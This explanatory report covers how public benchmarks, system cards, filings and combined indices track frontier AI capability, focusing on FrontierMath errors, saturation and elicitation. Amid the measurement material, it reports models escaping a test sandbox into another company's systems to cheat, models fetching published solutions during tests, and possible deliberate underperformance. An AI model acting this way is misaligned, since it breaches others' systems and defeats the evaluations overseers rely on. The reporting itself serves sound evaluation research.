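# The Public Capability Threshold of Frontier AI and How Public Records Document Its Shift

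## What a capability threshold is and which records show one being crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability, with a test or judgement for deciding whether a system has reached it. Researchers use thresholds to track progress, and companies and legislators use them to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. A threshold such as "translates news articles as well as a professional" is usable only once someone has specified the articles, the professionals and the judges. Until then, people have no agreed way to settle whether a system meets it.

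Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer legal questions and work on mathematics, unlike a program that only plays chess. People disagree about where the frontier begins. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability together with danger, and on the computing used in training, and adds that some people call the whole idea hype. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, requires a model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts both models and complete systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under either of the last two definitions, an unchanged model can leave the frontier because its rivals improved.

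The public capability threshold is the most that public evidence shows frontier AI can do at a given date. The phrase is a working description for this report, and nobody maintains an official number for it. The threshold can rise when somebody finds a better way to use an old model, and it can fall when a celebrated result turns out to be spurious. It can also be well below what the strongest systems can do, since developers may have models that no outsider has tested.

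### Whether, how often, and for whom

People who say "AI can now do this" may be answering any of three questions, and much of the argument about AI comes from people answering different ones. One example of such a task is preparing a household's tax return from a shoebox of receipts.

A single correct tax return, prepared by an AI system and checked by an accountant, is an existence proof. It shows that an AI system can do the task, but not how often or at what cost.

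The tester needs to know how often the system succeeds and at what price. Measuring the success rate means collecting, say, 200 shoeboxes of tax records before the trial starts and counting every failure. If the system gets one return in ten right, twenty independent attempts at the same shoebox will produce at least one correct return with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A demonstrator who shows only the best attempt can therefore make a system that fails nine times in ten look competent. If each attempt costs $2, a correct return costs $20 on average, plus an accountant's fee for working out which return is correct. For taxes, that checking might cost nearly as much as doing the job by hand. Checking a formal proof, a mathematical proof written so that a program can check every step, costs very little, which is one reason solved open problems in mathematics carry so much weight as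 evidence.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, draws much the same distinction. It separates reach (the hardest tasks a model can solve) from reliability and from efficiency, which it measures in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. These don't always improve together. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so one model solving a task doesn't guarantee that its successor can.

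Who can use a model also matters. If only the developer's staff and a few partners can run it, the model is unreleased and the public cannot use its abilities. A released model is one that outsiders can use. If it is also open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Access matters even more when the ability is dangerous. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the expected harm from a model by a factor that depends on how its developer releases it. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, vetted access as less than 1, and open weights possibly as more than 1, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. They chose these values for illustration.

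People with access to a model may still be unable to make use of it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, treats a threshold as relative to a particular actor, depending on the skill, money and equipment the actor already has and what the AI adds. Its biology examples show that results can vary widely with the exact question tested. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step lab work.

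### Four sorts of threshold

The simplest kind of capability threshold is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models and score the same way. For example, the threshold could be 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions, or some share of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. It's easy to check whether a model has reached a given score, but much harder to tell what that implies.

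The meaning of parity with a human group depends mostly on which group is chosen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes developers using PhD-level expertise in fields such as virology as a natural cut-off. If a novice with a model still performs well below the experts, the developer takes this as evidence that an important barrier to misuse remains. That reasoning assumes that the danger starts only near expert level. The comparison also depends on how much time the humans had, what they could look up and whether anyone paid them to try hard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) avoids human baselines in its own measurements because such baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

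A third kind of threshold is a level of risk named in a developer's safety framework, the published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. An earlier policy from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defined a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful increase in risk and a need for better safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this definition but objects that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI research, had numbers attached. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually then assesses whether it is safe to deploy with the safeguards in place. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a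 model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm to expect from it, so the same model could cross the first and not the second.

The last sort is a quantity specified in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. The figure doesn't directly measure what the model can do, but it has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before anyone has run a test.

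### What a test result depends on

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, a computing budget and sometimes further training. It can greatly change a model's measured capability. The UK AI Security Institute measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

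A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a set of software repair tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, on a public leaderboard for similar tasks, the same model's scores in different harnesses had a median spread of 15.6 percentage points, while repeat submissions of the same model and harness spread by 5.4 points.

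In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used harnesses, then reran the same pairings unchanged, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same pairing. For some models, though, cost differed between harnesses by as much as 3 to 4 times.

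This is probably the better experiment, since leaderboard entries come from different teams at different dates. But it covers only three well-developed products, and even among those, one model scored 14 points higher with one harness than with another. Good harnesses seem roughly interchangeable on average, but a poor one, or one that suits a model badly, can still make the model score far below its ability.

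Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four openly available base models (models before their final stages of training) keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out further questions from the same test in order, with the answers, and reproduced a typing error. When the researchers gave no credit for questions that leaked this way, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less. The correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but it also misses any copying that isn't word for word.

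A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and judged 29 to be highly saturated. A saturated benchmark can still show that models have mastered its tasks, but it can't measure further improvement.

A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a passed one. A system can do something if there is at least one way to get it to do so, and a genuine pass demonstrates one. A failure rules out only the prompts, tools and budget that the testers tried. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their capability results as lower bounds, with the test conditions attached. One UK AI Security Institute exercise simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30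 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models could not do the task. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail with today's tools and pass with tools that appear after its release. Some models may also underperform on purpose.

A low score is more informative when extra effort no longer raises it. This was the case on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model the Institute tested levelled off within its usual budget.

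Passes need checking too. In Liu and Han's early trials, the models could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of their attempts. CSIS recounts a more alarming case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The incident is fairly good evidence that the models could break into computers, but not that they could solve the test as set.

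### The records

Most of the evidence is in six kinds of public record. They include system cards, in which developers report a model's test results and safety findings, and reports by outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

| Record | Who writes it | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | Benchmark makers and testing firms | The harness and budget behind each score; often the newest models |
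| Preprints and proof repositories | Academic researchers and developers' own staff | Failed attempts, cost and human help; in tests of models, the date and settings |
| System cards and risk reports | The model's developer | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Public institutes and non-profit organisations | Models they had no access to; results beyond their budget |
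| Government publications | Agencies and expert panels | Whatever happened after the text was finished |
| Company filings | A company and its lawyers, for investors | Success rates and test conditions |

Academic papers can be among the most misleading of these records on the state of the frontier, even though they look the most careful. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models. They measured how far the models were behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which OpenAI's GPT-5 stands at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave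 a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. The size of the lag is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that the tested models were behind the frontier. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a headline that AI fails at diagnosis may rest on a cheap model that was already out of date when researchers tested it.

System cards are much more current, but readers have to trust much of what they report. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally.

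Government publications are easier to trust but take longer to appear. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the tasks most experts agreed AI could not do. Later that year, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics.

Company filings are the newest of these records. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played the danger down, with only a brief mention of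 existential risk. He also noted that the core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The filing is useful evidence of what the company expects to build but poor evidence of what its models can already do, because a warning that something "could" happen is compatible with almost any level of ability.

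## Benchmark scores and what happens when a test is saturated

A benchmark score is more direct evidence of ability than a company filing, but it can still mislead. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best scores rose from almost zero to almost perfect in under two years. During that time, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, found errors in 42% of the problems.

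### How FrontierMath works

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models already scored over 90% on older mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath* how they worked with more than 60 mathematicians to produce harder problems. Each problem had to be unpublished, so that models were unlikely to have seen it in training, and had to have an answer that a program could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics was supposed to be less than 1%. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problems for mistakes and ambiguities.

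The original FrontierMath problems fall into three tiers, from very hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems that a doctoral student might meet. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4, with 50 problems, in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

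In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. The limit is one million tokens per problem. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out of tokens more and more often, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

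Checking only the final answer makes grading fast and objective, but a model can get credit without proving anything. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved with numerical shortcuts he didn't intend. The solutions were valid, but they may not have required the understanding he meant to test.

In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. 量子位 reports that when the benchmark's Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the top score on it was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website suggested that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 scored problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September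 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

These scores don't all come from the same test. The 2% score is for the original set, and Epoch AI revised Tier 4 between the 38% and 97.6% scores. The change would still be large after any plausible adjustment for these differences.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, which is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's scores. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On the three lower tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results show no sign that OpenAI's access inflated this model's Tier 4 score.

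### Errors in the problems

Epoch AI knew from the start that some FrontierMath problems were faulty, but it greatly underestimated how many. A second review of a random sample in 2024 found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and in October 2025 Epoch AI considered 10% a cautious estimate of the error rate. According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. By 11 May 2026, the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* described most of the flags as probably valid.

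The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and had corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, this affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. AI models helped find many errors that expert reviewers had missed, even though the problems were supposed to be too hard for AI.

Faulty questions can make it look as though AI hasn't reached a threshold when it has. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 questions out of 100. A perfect mathematician would then score 70%, and no model could reach a threshold of 90% by answering correctly. As models improved, their scores would flatten out just below 70%, and observers would probably conclude that the last 30 questions were beyond AI.

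After the correction to FrontierMath, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73%, or from roughly 17 of 48 problems to 30 of 41. Removing seven bad problems could have raised the score to 41% at most, so most of the increase must have come from corrected problems, perhaps with some from ordinary variation between runs.

Correct answers have sometimes been marked wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, and it had to regrade GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. One of the public sample problems contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the question as written rather than the one its author intended. Akhtar and colleagues describe a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where many of the tasks that models often failed had tests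 that rejected working solutions.

The errors probably also distorted an attempt to estimate the limits of 2025 models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of the problems on a single run and 46% at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it failed every time. Across all models and runs, AI had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited runs would raise that figure to 70% at most. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it estimated that about 20% were out of reach.

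If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 67%. Some problems that seemed too hard were probably impossible for anyone to get right. It's hard to say how many, because not every error changes which answer is marked correct.

Errors like these can also make forecasts inaccurate. When the record on the lower tiers was 50%, FrontierMath's team expected saturation "in the next year or two", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

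### How few answers separate the top scores

The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public examples, so Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. The scores in OpenAI's announcement therefore represent small numbers of problems.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Correct answers out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
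| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Astra's lead of almost ten points over the Claude Fable models comes from four problems. Suppose Astra solved everything Fable 5.1 solved, plus those four. If the two models were equally good, so that either was equally likely to be the one that solved each of the four, one of them would get all four one time in eight. OpenAI's table gives Fable 5 a score of 87.8%, while 量子位 gives it 90.2%, a difference of one correct answer. Someone who sees both scores might mistake the difference for an improvement in the model.

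Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Every problem has now been solved at least once, though not necessarily by the same model or in the same run. The last problem was another of Pantone's, and this time he judged the solution to be close to his own.

A model can saturate Tier 4 while much of mathematics remains beyond it. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra scored 3% on the benchmark of the same name, a set of 68 questions that mathematicians hadn't settled.

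OpenAI's announcement named two more benchmarks that Astra had saturated, but Astra scored much lower on both under different conditions. ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it reuse its earlier reasoning and 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may account for much of the difference, but the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit.

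Published scores can change, so it also helps to record when a score was looked up. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published results after the launch and kept changing others.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues judged 29 of 60 benchmarks to be highly saturated. To choose the 60, they started with the 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers and added widely cited ones from academic papers. They then kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards.

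Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences and are also near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are close together but low, they call the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model might still outscore the others.

Akhtar and colleagues measure the bunching by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how far apart chance alone would put the two scores. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher.

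For the five Tier 4 scores in the table above, the formula gives about 0.18, which counts as low even though Epoch AI has declared the benchmark saturated. This is because the index depends on how far apart the top models are, and these five range from 73% to 98%. Tier 4 is still useful for ranking models weaker than Astra, but it can't measure much improvement beyond Astra.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that delay saturation. Most of the usual precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks that required written answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49 for English-only ones. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

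Age and size mattered more. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent factors once the analysis took the others into account. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

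Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, but expert design doesn't seem to have delayed saturation for long. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. By September 2026, all five models with a score on its first version in OpenAI's table were between 97.5% and 98.5%.

The ranking of benchmarks in this study is more reliable than the count of 29. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly the number of questions affected the index, the order stayed much the same, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks remained in the same category, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. They recommend that benchmark makers use more questions, replace them regularly, publish the margin of error, and decide in advance when to retire the test. This advice doesn't depend on the exact count.

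### Whether a hard test can still set an upper limit

Developers and safety researchers once used hard benchmarks to rank models and to reassure themselves that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. If a model failed badly at graduate-level science questions, it seemed unlikely to be much help to someone designing a weapon. A low score gave a rough upper bound on what the model could do, which was often convincing enough even though better elicitation might have raised the score.

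Developers can argue that a model is not dangerous by pointing to tests it fails, but there are fewer and fewer such tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs get 65%. The six models in OpenAI's September table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a difference of about seven questions. METR's task-length measurements have also saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. A near-perfect score can't show where a model's ability stops, so a developer who wants to argue that the model is not dangerous needs other evidence.

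Replacing a saturated test is expensive because testers have to pay people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, which at $300 an hour is nearly $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The work also takes months, and in that time models may improve enough to saturate the new test before its release.

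In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of its benchmark builders, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, are less gloomy. Adamczewski accepts that costs are rising but expects the value of good measurements to rise with them. He argues that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one that still worked would be extremely valuable. He also guesses that AI tools roughly double his speed in building benchmarks, though he is very unsure of the number. Burnham recommends releasing a few sample tasks early to find out whether models can already do them before spending months on the rest. He says a benchmark that is saturated on the day of its release is still informative because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result.

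Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old kind of test as text-only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in hours, and within human ability. Burnham proposes making harder tests by giving up at least one of those features. Epoch AI's staff tried this by photographing the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking models at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which seems to take people well under half an hour. A test can also go beyond what humans know, as FrontierMath: Open Problems does with questions that mathematicians have failed to answer.

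Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, gives some support to both sides. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and has to rebuild the program so that it behaves identically. The tasks can get harder almost without limit, since some programs have tens of millions of lines. Yet models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. They hadn't rebuilt the largest programs tried so far, which had around 100,000 lines, but Adamczewski's best guess was that they would with a bigger budget.

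Burnham and Adamczewski argue convincingly that people can keep building tests that separate strong models, but those tests don't restore the upper bound on dangerous capability. A model that misreads furniture diagrams might still be excellent at writing malicious software, so its low score doesn't show that it is safe. Safety arguments need a test that models fail on an ability close to the dangerous one, with enough elicitation and sound enough questions to make the failure believable. Even FrontierMath, which had substantial funding and prominent mathematicians among its contributors, produced low scores that made AI look weaker than it was.

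### Knowledge and guessing

On FrontierMath, a wrong answer earns the same zero as no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score, and the score doesn't show how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed a benchmark that does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

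The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. The rest are questions it declines to answer or gets partly correct.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out the questions that had become saturated, so most models' scores dropped although the models hadn't changed. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Those wrong answers made up about 57% of the 21% of questions it failed to get right, and this proportion is its hallucination rate. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had rates of 4%.

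A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version in September 2026, at 1%.

Which matters more depends on whether the user can check the answers. A hypothetical model that got 60% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 4% would answer fewer than 2 out of 100 questions wrongly, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. Its main score would be about 58, well below Fable's 67. Someone with a reference book at hand would probably still choose Fable, but a nurse checking a dose in a hurry might be safer with the hypothetical model.

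## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Most benchmarks can distinguish between models only within part of the range of ability. FrontierMath Tier 4 is now saturated, and it could not have ranked the models of 2023 because they would all have scored about zero. To compare models released several years apart, researchers have to combine results from tests that the models did not all take.

Averaging a model's benchmark scores is misleading because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A model that scores 40% on FrontierMath is almost certainly better at mathematics than one that scores 90% on a school-level test. A fixed set of tests also stops being useful once models saturate it, so the tests have to change. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, tracked the leading developers on an index from Artificial Analysis until November 2026. A new version of that index then included only the newest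 models, so Globaia could no longer show the period since 2023 and switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method behind the ECI. The method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and has models in the ranking, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch AI holds full rights.

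### One scale for different tests

The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability P that a candidate answers a question correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, a, measures how sharply the question separates candidates just below its difficulty from those just above it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability.

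A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, whatever the slope. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% at slope 1 and 88% at slope 2. If its ability is one unit below, the chance is 27% and 12%, respectively.

The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question and a model's score on it as P. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. X's ability is then one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. Model Y took only the new benchmark and scored 50%. Its ability therefore equals the new benchmark's difficulty, which is one unit above X's ability. The formula predicts that Y would score 88% on the old benchmark.

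With real results, nobody knows the slopes in advance and no set of values matches every score exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit the scores best. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. A model needs results on at least four of the index's benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes can differ. The coding benchmark WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark ranks models close to its difficulty well but quickly becomes useless for models further away.

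The formula also shows why saturated tests are poor evidence. On ARC-AGI's curve, one extra percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points for a model scoring 50%, but a full point for a model scoring 95%. A faulty answer key or a lucky guess can therefore cause an error about five times as large in the stronger model's estimate.

A perfect score is a bigger problem, because σ never reaches 1 and a model with 100% would need infinite ability. Whoever fits the index has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. On ARC-AGI's curve, 99% puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 33 points above. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the current version of the index.

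### Anchors, refits and margins of error

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions. Adding 10 to all of them would leave the predictions the same, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning scores to two models, much as the Celsius scale assigns temperatures to the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

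Epoch AI refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. A new benchmark may show that an older one was easier than it seemed, which lowers the score of every model that relied on the older one. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in Epoch AI's earlier data to 153.06 in its September 2026 data. The score of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell further, from 126 in the September data to 122 on Globaia's chart in November. A measure of progress since GPT-4 is more reliable when both scores come from the same edition, because mixing these two editions would change the result by 4 points.

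Margins of error are widest for old and obscure models. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, but from 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. Claude Fable 5, near the top, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. It had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, far less than either model's margin of error.

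### The leading scores in autumn 2026

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores at Astra's launch. Later scores come from two issues of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, dated 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Model | ECI at Astra's launch | Later ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | 174 (November) |
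| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 (November) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 (October) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no score yet | 166 (October) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | none given |

Astra's score rose three points in about two months. New benchmark results and a change of method may both have contributed. OpenAI had also revised some of Astra's published results upward after the launch.

In November, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible value of an AI model's ability. The switch moved the scores of AI models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives its advantages as better-justified margins and direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude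 Fable 5.1. A difference can be nearly certain even when two AI models' intervals overlap, because their scores share some of the error. If the fit misjudges a benchmark that both took, both scores move in the same direction. These probabilities assume that the formula is right and that the benchmarks are a fair sample of what "capable" means.

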